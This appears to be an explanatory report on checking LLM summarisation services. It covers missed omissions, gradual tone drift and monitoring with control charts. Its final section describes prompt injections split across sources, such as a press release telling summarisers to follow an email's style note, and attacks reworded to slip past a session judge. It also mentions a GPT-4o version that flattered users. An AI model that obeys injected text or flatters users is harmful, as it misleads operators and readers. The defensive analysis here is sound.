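These results come from one family of GPT models. A Gemini judge was also much better at catching added or altered content than omissions. However, when it scored faithfulness and completeness together, it flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. The GPT judges had step-by-step reasoning switched off, but Gemini could not run without it. Any difference between them could therefore come from the model, the reasoning, or both.

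### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

Combining eight answers, rather than using a single one, raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.036 on average. Rewording had little more effect. The researchers' production judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting it slightly reduced the share of omissions caught, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%. Each of the three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

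The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One new prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on paired discrimination for the notes GEPA used for selection, but 2.3 points lower on notes GEPA had not used.

An earlier GEPA run had produced a more promising prompt, which the researchers call the evolved prompt. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The judge couldn't do this properly at the time because its reasoning was turned off and its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). With reasoning turned on and a limit of 12,000 tokens, the same prompt became the most sensitive usable detector in the study.

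### Listing the facts, then looking for each one

Fox and colleagues also built this method as a pipeline of separate steps:

1. An extraction model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note can't influence the list.
2. Another model call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
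3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. A second search looks for any fact that the judge marked absent.
5. A rule flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

For the company briefing, the list would include "A supplier is suing the company", so the judge would have a specific fact to look for and would have to say whether the briefing contains it.

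The list accounts for only about a third of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict for each fact, reached 0.786. Reasoning raised the ordinary judge's result to only 0.670.

Averaging the verdicts would lose much of the benefit. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes the average. On notes set aside for testing, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts used the same verdicts and caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

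The table compares the two methods on the full test set.

| | Pipeline | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

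If these rates applied to 1,000 briefings, of which 100 lacked an important fact, the pipeline would flag 25 faulty briefings and 24 sound ones for $450. The evolved prompt would flag 37 faulty briefings and 56 sound ones for $46. These prices exclude the reviewer's time. Looking for one named fact takes less time than rereading a whole briefing against its sources. The pipeline's price falls to about $0.14 per note when several notes share one fact list.

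An operator can't simply adjust one method to match the other. Making the evolved prompt stricter about what it flags cut its catch rate to 14.3%. Extending the pipeline's rule to supporting facts raised its catch rate to 59.0%, but it also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes leave out many supporting facts. Such false flags could be a bigger problem for a one-page briefing on a long filing, which has to leave out nearly everything.

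The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented statements, because adding one doesn't remove any fact from the list. An operator who uses it needs a separate check for faithfulness.

The pipeline may have an unfair advantage because it works much like the process that built the test. Fox and colleagues respond that a cruder fact-listing method with different prompts reached 0.801 on the same held-out pairs. They also report that a physician reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge, and sided with the pipeline every time. That physician was Fox, who designed the study, though the review didn't reveal which judge had given which verdict. Fox's address is at Composo, and the researchers declare that they build evaluation tools commercially. They have released the test set, prompts and judgements, so others can rerun most of the comparison.

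### A fact removed in one place and restated in another

Neither method can reliably detect an omission when the note still states the fact somewhere else. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section while the diagnosis still refers to it. Of the 57 omissions of this kind in the test set, the pipeline caught none and the evolved prompt caught 4 (7.0%), which is about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

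The reason is straightforward for the pipeline. Its judge looks for the fact anywhere in the note, finds it and marks it present.

A reader who finishes such a note will probably find the fact, so it's debatable whether the note is faulty. Fox and colleagues respond that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A clinician who checks only the allergy section, say, could miss an allergy mentioned under the treatment plan. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong there, but they haven't tested this.

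### Notes from commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes written by three commercial scribes from simulated consultations. A panel had verified an omission in 87 notes and found no error in the other 174. With the settings from the test set, the pipeline caught 51.7% of the omissions but flagged 22.4% of the notes without a verified error. The evolved prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. The false alarm rate was 8.3 times as high as on the test set for the pipeline and 7.1 times as high for the evolved prompt.

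The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each ordinary commercial scribe note, compared with 1.1 from each repaired note in the test set. Some of the false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the panel didn't count. The panel's count depends heavily on how strict it is. In one experiment, changing its strictness moved the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%.

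After the researchers reset its threshold on the commercial notes, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. The best of the eight ordinary judges caught 29.9%, up from 8.3% on the test set, with 9.8% false alarms. Fact listing still did better, but its lead was smaller than on the test set. This may be because commercial notes often have several faults, so an ordinary judge can flag a note for a different fault and get credit for the omission.

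The researchers didn't reset the pipeline's threshold, so they haven't shown that any setting gives acceptably few false alarms on these notes. Its explanations were more encouraging. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them its explanation matched the fact that the panel had found missing, judging by overlap in wording. An operator who adopts either method will need to set its threshold using a sample of their own documents.

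### Does finding an omission mean redoing the work?

A legal argument suggests that such methods can't avoid repeating the original research. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines New York's rules on AI in court filings, including a model rule that requires users to "carefully review" anything they file. A lawyer can look up every case that a draft cites, but if the draft leaves out a decision that the court has to follow, nothing in the text points to it. Williams concludes that the only way to find the missing decision is to redo the research that the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output can't satisfy the duty even in principle. The problem also arises in practice, and a New York judge has complained of AI-generated filings that ignore controlling appellate decisions.

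The clinical results support much of this argument. Judges using an open question about the finished note did little better than chance, while the pipeline went back to the transcript and repeated part of the scribe's work. It had to repeat the reading but not write another note, and it could reuse the list for other notes on the same consultation. The result was still unreliable, since the pipeline missed three-quarters of the omissions in the test set.

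The argument that automated checks miss omissions is strongest when the source has no clear boundary. A consultation has one transcript, which a model can read from start to finish, but a missing precedent could be anywhere in the case law. If the original search didn't retrieve it, a fact list drawn from the retrieved documents won't contain it. Similarly, a fact list for a company briefing will leave out a lawsuit if the program didn't collect the filing that mentions it.

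Reviewing the output can sometimes reveal an omission, though Williams says it never can. A lawyer who already knows the leading case will notice its absence without repeating the research. An operator can also require the output to address a topic, for example by including a line for pending lawsuits in every briefing. If a lawsuit is pending, the model must then either describe it or write "none", which is a false claim that a check can compare with the filing. Such requirements work only for facts that someone thought to ask about in advance.

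## How can tone shift gradually without failing a check?

The service's praise for some companies gradually shifted from "steady" to "strong" in briefings that contained no wrong figures and left out no lawsuits. Those briefings would pass checks of both their facts and their completeness.

Tone can shift in such a service in three ways. A model may describe a company more warmly than the company's own filing does, in which case the whole shift happens in one summary. To find it, an operator has to compare the summary with its source. Tone may also change a little each time a model rewrites a text, for instance when one call drafts a briefing, another shortens it and another applies the house style. An operator can find this shift by comparing the latest version with the original. Finally, the service's output may change over time because someone updated the model or the prompt, even if the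 service drafts each briefing only once. Comparing this month's briefings with those from a fixed earlier date shows this change.

### Why fact checks pass a change of tone

"Revenue rose 2%, a steady result" and "Revenue rose 2%, a strong result" make the same claim about revenue, so a fact check finds the same support for both. The adjective is an assessment, which a filing rarely contradicts.

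*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025), a study of how to improve news summaries, provides good evidence of this. In 60 test articles, annotators had marked the morally loaded words. With a plain prompt, Llama-3-70B kept an average of 5.85 of these words in its summary. When the prompt listed the words and asked the model to keep them, the average rose to 10.02. Two automated measures of factual consistency barely changed. SummaC, an entailment score, went from 0.39 to 0.37, and QAFactEval, which tests the summary with questions about the article, went from 3.76 to 3.72. An operator who saw only those two scores couldn't have told which summaries kept more of the article's moral language.

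Accuracy scores can also miss changes in tone when web browsers' built-in tools summarise news. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 US news articles from Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In Edge, the article supported an average of 88.5% of a summary's sentences for left-leaning outlets and 88.0% for right-leaning ones. But Edge's summary was more neutral than the article for 53% of right-leaning articles, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones.

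Changes in certainty are easier to catch in principle. "The drug may cause headaches" does not support "The drug causes headaches", so a strict entailment model or LLM judge could reject the second sentence. A smaller change, such as from "suggests" to "shows", is more likely to pass.

### Shifts between a source and its summary

In media research, framing means choosing facts and wording that make one interpretation of an event stand out. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often framing appears in summaries of BBC articles. One human-written summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal", though both summaries can be compatible with the facts.

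Their dataset, FIFO, has 15,499 summaries from 27 summarisation models, from small ones such as BART to GPT-4, Claude and Llama. A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert labelled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a colleague. The jury's agreement with these labels was 0.616 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

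Pastorino and Moosavi then used the expert labels to correct the jury. Experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had called unframed. If the jury labels a share p of a model's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

framing rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

On this measure, about 53% of human-written summaries of political news were framed, compared with 31% for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate for political news, and many exceeded it for health and science. Models with extra training on human-written summaries from the same collection had lower rates than the same models without it.

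These rates describe groups of summaries and are of little use for judging any single one. The correction forces every rate to lie between 16.3% and 77.8%, and it is based only on model-written summaries, so it may fit the human-written ones less well. The labels also describe only the summary, so they don't show whether its framing was already in the article.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label each summary and its source as positive, neutral or negative, then counted how often the two labels differed. For 1,000 Amazon reviews, they differed in 14.5% of summaries by Llama-3-8B, 14.9% by Llama-3.2-3B, 16.0% by GPT-3.5-turbo and 34.5% by Phi-3-mini. For 1,000 news interviews, they differed in 21.9% to 26.2% of summaries, depending on the model. All four models are old and three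 are small. Some of the differences are probably labelling errors, since a text on the border between neutral and negative could receive either label.

In their breakdown by direction, GPT-3.5-turbo changed 8.6% of the interviews from neutral to negative and 11.2% from negative to neutral. If negative counts as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1, the average over all the interviews rose by only 0.036, although 24.8% of the summaries had a different label from the original interview. An operator who charts average tone should therefore also chart the share of summaries whose tone differs from the source.

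The browser summaries were more likely to reduce anger or fear than to introduce it. Averaged over the three browsers, 56.1% of angry articles received a less angry summary, and 2.3% of articles without anger received an angry one. The gap was smaller for fear, which the summaries reduced for 21.2% of fearful articles and introduced for 11.7% of the others. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) calls a systematic move towards neutral tone "sentiment drift". It reports evidence that a main cause is KL regularisation, a training penalty that discourages a model from departing far from a reference model's word choices.

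### Shifts from rewriting a text

Rewriting can make a text more negative or more positive instead of more neutral. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several older models to improve argumentative texts. The English texts became more negative, while a set of short German ones became much more positive. An operator therefore has to measure the direction of the shift on the texts the service handles.

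In *Voice Under Revision* (April 2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. Three prompts asked each model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, simply to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, including contractions, first-person pronouns, emotion words and commas. When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed each feature in the same direction as one another. On average, contractions fell by 31%, emotion words rose by 14% and commas rose by 67%.

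Van Nuenen measured each change with Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is large. Ignoring direction, the average across the 13 features was 1.11 for "improve", 1.16 for "rewrite" and 0.76 for the prompt that asked the model to keep the voice. That request reduced the average change by about a third. It roughly halved the change in emotion words and word length, but reduced the change in first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such a prompt is better at limiting what a model adds than at preserving what it tends to remove.

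A similarity check would have passed nearly all of these rewrites. On average, GPT-5.4's versions had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the original stories, Claude's had 0.85 and Gemini's had 0.84, while random pairs of texts averaged 0.22. The production check that Frias audited had a threshold of 0.60. Van Nuenen reasonably treats the high scores as confirmation that the rewrites kept the content, but Frias's results show that an edit can reverse the meaning and score just as high.

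An LLM can change what a text conveys even when asked only for light edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with expert feedback and the students' own revisions. They gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions changed the essays slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

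One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready until it could "truly reap their advantages". It also changed the student's claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. A careful fact check could find that reversal because it alters the content, but the missing "perhaps" and the more hopeful ending are shifts of tone.

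Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty by itself. In one example, a radiology report offers chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a paraphrase by Qwen3 8B states it as the explanation. For an original text x and a rewrite y, they define the shift as

δ = c(y) − c(x)

where c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero.

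When five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, the distortion rate ranged from 37.5% for GPT-5.4-nano to 64.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. For sentences from radiology reports, it ranged from 24.3% to 38.3%. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. People do this too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which media coverage inflated around 30% of scientific findings. Warning the models in the prompt reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

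### What happens over many rounds

Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

Experiments on text similarity are just as mixed. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) compared successive paraphrases with the original text and found that, for most models, similarity dropped at the first step and then roughly held. The paper also describes a slight tendency for similarity to alternate between two levels. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), by contrast, 30 news documents kept moving away from their originals as models rephrased them. The decline was steepest when Llama, Mistral and Gemma all took part in the chain. This is a warning for services that send a draft through several models, although similarity scores reflect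 wording and content more than tone.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested more demanding edits. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields of work, with pairs of instructions, the second of which should undo the first. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program could score the damage without anyone writing a correct answer. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. In a longer test, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60% by the hundredth edit and was still falling.

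In these experiments, the damage was to content. A document would survive several rounds almost intact and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one round. Such drops accounted for about 80% of the total loss. In the strongest models, most of the loss came from content that was still present but wrong, rather than from missing content.

### Shifts when the model or the prompt changes

A service that drafts each briefing once, from fresh sources, avoids the build-up from repeated rewriting, but its tone can still change when the operator replaces the model. Given the same instruction to improve a story, GPT-5.4 changed van Nuenen's 13 features by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.45. Moving from GPT-5.4 to Gemini would more than double the effect on style with no change to the prompt. The browsers also differ, with Edge toning down 73%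 of angry articles, Chrome 53% and Comet 42%.

Changing only the prompt can matter as much. Claude 4.5 Haiku distorted the certainty of 48.1% of scientific findings when Belem and colleagues asked for a paraphrase, and 74.8% when they asked for a version in the style of *The New York Times*. In the *Times* style, it replaced hedges with verbs like "discovered", as science journalists often do. The same change of prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's distortion rate by only 6.8 percentage points.

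Providers also update models without the operator doing anything, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. None of these experiments followed a working service through a series of updates, so they indicate how large a jump could be but not how often one happens.

### The moving baseline

The briefing service's monitor compares each week with the weeks just before it. Suppose that s₁, s₂ and so on are the average tone scores for successive weeks, and that the monitor raises an alarm when two neighbouring weeks differ by more than a limit ε. The total change since the start is the sum of the weekly steps:

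sₙ − s₀ = (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)

Every step can be within the limit while the total grows to as much as n × ε.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the tone scores of the service's individual briefings. With 1,000 briefings a week, the weekly average varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ/√1000, or 0.032σ. The difference between two weekly averages has a standard deviation of about 0.045σ, so a limit of three standard deviations is 0.134σ. If the tone becomes warmer by 0.5σ over 26 weeks, it changes by about 0.019σ a week, which is a seventh of the limit. The monitor will probably not raise an alarm at any point in the half-year, even though the total change is nearly four times the limit.

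If the monitor had compared every week with week 0, using data the service already had, the same limit would have raised an alarm in about week 7. Real figures would be less regular, because the mix of companies changes from week to week and results may be better in some seasons than others.

Laban and colleagues' average scores show the same pattern. After successive pairs of edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 96.8, 93.5, 91.4, 88.9, 86.6 and so on down to 80.9. A rule that allowed a fall of up to 5 points from the previous version would have passed every step, despite a total loss of 19.1 points. Comparing each version with the previous one would work better for a single document, because so much of the damage came in large drops, but it requires a good measure of damage. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of the 52 fields, and found that general similarity measures,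 including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in those programs' scores.

The choice of baseline also affects research. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) plots how similar each of 50 successive rephrasings is to the one before it. A chain that changes by the same small amount each round appears as a flat line on this plot. The example texts show that some chains keep drifting, while others soon settle into a short cycle.

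### Fixed references and paired scores

An operator could keep the baseline fixed by storing the sources for 100 companies together with briefings that an editor has approved. After each change of model or prompt, the service would draft those 100 briefings again, and a judge would compare them with the approved ones. Because the sources are identical, any consistent difference beyond the random variation between runs must come from the system. Van Nuenen compared the three models in much the same way, giving each the same 300 stories.

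A stored set can't show how the service handles new kinds of source, so the operator also needs to test current briefings. The judge also has to stay the same, because scores may change when a provider updates the judge's model, even if the briefings haven't changed. If the model is updated, the operator should have the new judge score the stored briefings again.

Scoring tone one text at a time works poorly. Belem and colleagues found that existing classifiers for rating a single text's certainty gave high scores to nearly everything, so the scores barely separated moderate certainty from high. Comparing the rewrite with its source worked better. They showed GPT-5.4-mini both texts, labelled only A and B, and asked which expressed its main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale. They asked again with the order reversed and counted the pair as a tie if the model chose a different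 text each time.

To test this judge, they had 129 people rate 240 pairs of texts. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the group's average rating, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. But the people agreed only weakly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge is therefore a fair guide to readers' average opinion but unreliable on any one sentence.

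Narrower questions may help catch gradual shifts in tone. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty, including whether the summary drops hedging words such as "may" or "suggests" and whether it turns a hypothesis into an established fact. A reviewer can verify a "yes" to either question by finding the words in the source, but a score of 3 out of 5 is harder to verify.

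### Adding up small deviations

An operator with a score and a fixed baseline still has to notice a small, lasting shift among scores that vary a good deal anyway. Factories have the same problem when they monitor, say, the width of a machined part. The usual control chart raises an alarm when one measurement is more than three standard deviations from the normal average. If the true average rises by half a standard deviation, each item has a chance of about 0.0062 of crossing the upper limit and about 0.0002 of crossing the lower one, so the first alarm takes 1/0.0064, or about 155 items, on average.

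A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the deviations together so that small ones in the same direction eventually count. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* first converts each score x into standard deviations from the normal average μ₀:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ₀) / σ₀

It then keeps a running sum that starts at 0:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the floor at 0 prevents a run of low scores from hiding a later rise. A matching sum, with −zᵢ in place of zᵢ, detects a fall. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

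For the briefing service, suppose a judge scores how favourable each briefing is compared with its filing. Briefings from the approved period average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. After an update, the true average rises to 55, a shift of half a standard deviation. The first six scores might be these:

| Briefing | Score x | z | z − 0.5 | Running sum C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
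| 2 | 66 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 43 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 52 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 68 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 57 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

None of these scores is near the three-standard-deviation limit of 80. The running sum hasn't reached 5 either, but on average it will after 38 briefings. The next table gives the average number of items before an alarm for shifts of other sizes. Most of the figures are from the textbook chapter. JMP, which makes statistics software, publishes the row for a quarter of a standard deviation and the same values as the chapter for half.

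| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Limit of three standard deviations | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum finds small shifts sooner and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect very large shifts, so the chapter recommends running both charts.

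These settings aren't ideal for a shift of half a standard deviation. The average of z is then 0.5, and subtracting k reduces it to 0, so the sum reaches 5 only through random variation. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best value of k is half the shift the operator wants to detect, which here would be 0.25. With a smaller k, h has to be higher to keep false alarms equally rare.

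The cumulative sum helps more when the service scores few briefings. If an editor rates five a week by hand, it finds the shift in about eight weeks (38 briefings), compared with 31 weeks (155 briefings) for the slower chart, and raises a false alarm about once in 93 weeks. If an LLM judge scores all 1,000 briefings each week, either chart will probably find the shift within the first week, but the cumulative sum will also raise about two false alarms a week. An operator with that much data can raise h or chart weekly averages instead. These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores and a known baseline average, and a judge's five-point ratings fit those assumptions only roughly.

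The chart also depends on keeping μ₀, the normal average, fixed. If an operator recalculates it every month from the latest briefings, it will gradually move with the tone, and the chart won't flag the shift.

### Which shifts count as errors?

An alarm shows that the tone has changed, but the operator still has to decide whether the change is bad. A company's filing can settle whether a revenue figure is wrong, but researchers disagree about what tone a summary should have. Xia and colleagues count less anger and less partisan language in a news summary as an improvement. Liscio and colleagues count the loss of moral language as a fault, because journalists choose such words deliberately. A summary that softened a condemnation would therefore score well in the first study and badly in the second. Liscio and colleagues give the example "The NGOs criticized the US plan", which is accurate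 but hides how strongly the organisations condemned it.

A large gain on a measure of tone can also bring only a small gain in readers' ratings. When Liscio and colleagues gave Llama the list of marked words, the number it kept in its summaries rose by 71%. Crowd workers rated how well the summaries preserved the moral framing at 3.33 out of 5, up from 3.15 with the plain prompt.

Even a welcome shift toward neutrality is hard to judge when it is uneven. The browsers' summaries were more neutral than the original for 41.2% of pro-Republican articles, but only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. After reading examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect differences in how the original articles expressed their partisanship, rather than political bias in the tools.

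An operator can avoid some of these disputes by deciding on the intended tone in advance. For example, a briefing might need to be exactly as certain as the filing but less promotional. The judge can then score certainty and promotional language separately, and an alarm about certainty would always call for investigation. If the operator later chooses a warmer style, an editor should approve a new reference set and record the reason, because otherwise each reset moves the baseline again.

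A style guide can also define some words in ways a program can test. If it allows "strong" only for revenue growth above 10%, then calling a 2% rise strong becomes a factual error, and an ordinary rule can catch it in the first briefing.

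## Why is a prompt injection spread over several sources hard to detect?

One briefing left out the lenders' conditions because a press release contained an instruction for summarisers to follow a style note in a separate email. Neither document contained enough on its own to trigger an input filter that checked each one separately.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An LLM receives the operator's instruction to write a briefing in the same sequence of text as the filing, the news articles and the emails. Prompt injection works because models can't reliably tell trusted instructions from the other text in a prompt (Liu, Jia and colleagues, *LongPIBench*, 2026). Converting files to plain text adds to the problem because the evidence against a passage may be in the original file's layout or fonts, which the model never receives (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026).

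A detector can't recognise an injection from its wording alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. That instruction is content to report if the user wants a summary of the document, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the model to carry out the document's instructions.

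A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared how 15 models classified web pages with how they behaved when working on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that frontier models resist injections better than older ones but remain vulnerable, especially to attackers who adapt to the defence.

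### What makes an injection "spread"

Chang and colleagues' taxonomy, from November 2026, classifies prompt injections by nine properties, including fragmentation, which is whether the attack is split across inputs. A single-payload injection specifies the whole attack in one input, even if the model then takes many steps. A multi-payload injection, such as the press release and the email, needs complementary instructions or data from several inputs that the attacker controls. The model may read those inputs together or weeks apart.

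Researchers have tested injections spread over several sources much less than other kinds. Only one of the six publicly documented attacks that Chang and colleagues examined was multi-payload, and of nine benchmarks, only StepJack was designed to study such attacks. Chang and colleagues also found that 19 of the 144 possible pairs of attack properties never appeared together in a benchmark attack, and most of these gaps were among the rarer properties. A defence can therefore block almost every attack in a standard benchmark without having been tested against a spread injection.

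A false claim repeated in several sources is a different problem from a prompt injection. Suppose five news articles wrongly report that a company has repaid a loan. A model that repeats the claim has followed its instructions correctly but used false information. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which is about planted false claims like this, treats hijacking a model's behaviour as a related but distinct problem. The two need different checks because the articles contain no instruction to find, and the press release and the email may contain no false statement.

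### Why screening each document fails

Suppose a detector gives each document d a suspicion score s(d). An input filter that screens documents separately stops a bundle of n documents if

max(s(d₁), s(d₂), …, s(dₙ)) > t

where t is the threshold. In a spread injection, each document could have come from an innocent sender, so its score is like an innocent document's. What makes the two documents suspicious is their combined effect, and no term in the formula measures that.

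Detectors can do well when the whole instruction is on one page. In *BrowseSafe++*, a small detector scored 98.3 out of 100 on web pages, on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. But detectors respond partly to hostile wording. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that three of them gave near-zero scores to harmless-sounding instructions inside ordinary documents.

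Screening one interaction at a time also fails when an injection stays in a system's stored data and takes effect in a later session. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) tested this with whole injections rather than fragments. The detector Prompt-Guard-86M flagged 3.7% of them when they arrived and 15.3% when they reappeared. A newer version of the detector flagged none on arrival and 0.4% on reappearance.

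### Screening combinations

The obvious remedy is to screen documents together. The number of groups of k documents that a program can form from n documents is

n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

Twenty documents form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. A program that checked every group of two or more would run 1,048,555 checks for a single briefing.

Even stopping at triples means 1,330 checks per briefing. If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless groups, the service would get an average of 1.3 false alarms per briefing, or 1,330 a week. The small *BrowseSafe++* detector's best false-alarm rate was 1.35%, which would mean about 18 false alarms per briefing.

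### Reading everything at once

Checking the whole bundle at once avoids this problem, but long inputs make detection harder. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on long research papers, CVs, code changes and email threads, some of which contained an injection. Most detectors either missed many attacks or flagged many clean inputs. Prompt Guard flagged at most 4% of clean inputs but missed 37% to 98% of attacks, depending on the task. The most balanced detector, Attention Tracker, missed up to 21% of attacks and flagged 23% to 43% of clean inputs.

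Liu and colleagues then varied only the length of the input. Attacks against PromptLocate, a defence that finds and removes the injected passage, succeeded 13% of the time when the input was a paper's abstract and 45% when it was the full paper. For MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 0% to 78%. They can't say whether the extra text diluted the signal or the position of the injection mattered. The models in these tests were small. Each injection was in one place, so the tests measured only how length affects detection.

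Cutting a long input into segments reduced the misses but produced more false alarms. It may also split a spread injection across segments, so that its parts are again checked separately. Filtering out irrelevant passages helps somewhat. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's query, but attackers who adapted to it still succeeded 23.2% of the time on long inputs. If the user asked for a summary of a company, the filter would probably keep an injected note on how to summarise it, because the note would count as relevant.

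### Memory across sessions

The parts of a spread injection may arrive in different sessions, and a detector can connect them only if it keeps information from the earlier ones. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three setups on 26 attacks and 28 innocent scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in all three, and it read either each session alone, the whole log at once, or a buffer of up to 50 entries that a program had ranked as most unusual.

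In the original attacks, at least one session looked suspicious by itself. Azarafrooz then had another model reword those sessions to get them past the single-session judge. For 12 attacks, the judge passed all the reworded sessions.

| What the judge read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Innocent scenarios flagged (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 12 |
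| The whole log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The 50-entry buffer | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The judge that read the whole log did no better than the one that read each session alone. It caught 5 of the 12 attacks that the single-session judge no longer caught, but missed 6 that the single-session judge still caught. The logs fitted within the model's input limit, so the whole-log judge had all the evidence. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to the many sessions that looked like authorised work, which diluted that evidence. Flagging a scenario whenever any of the three judges did would have caught 21 of the 26 attacks, but would also have flagged at least 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios.

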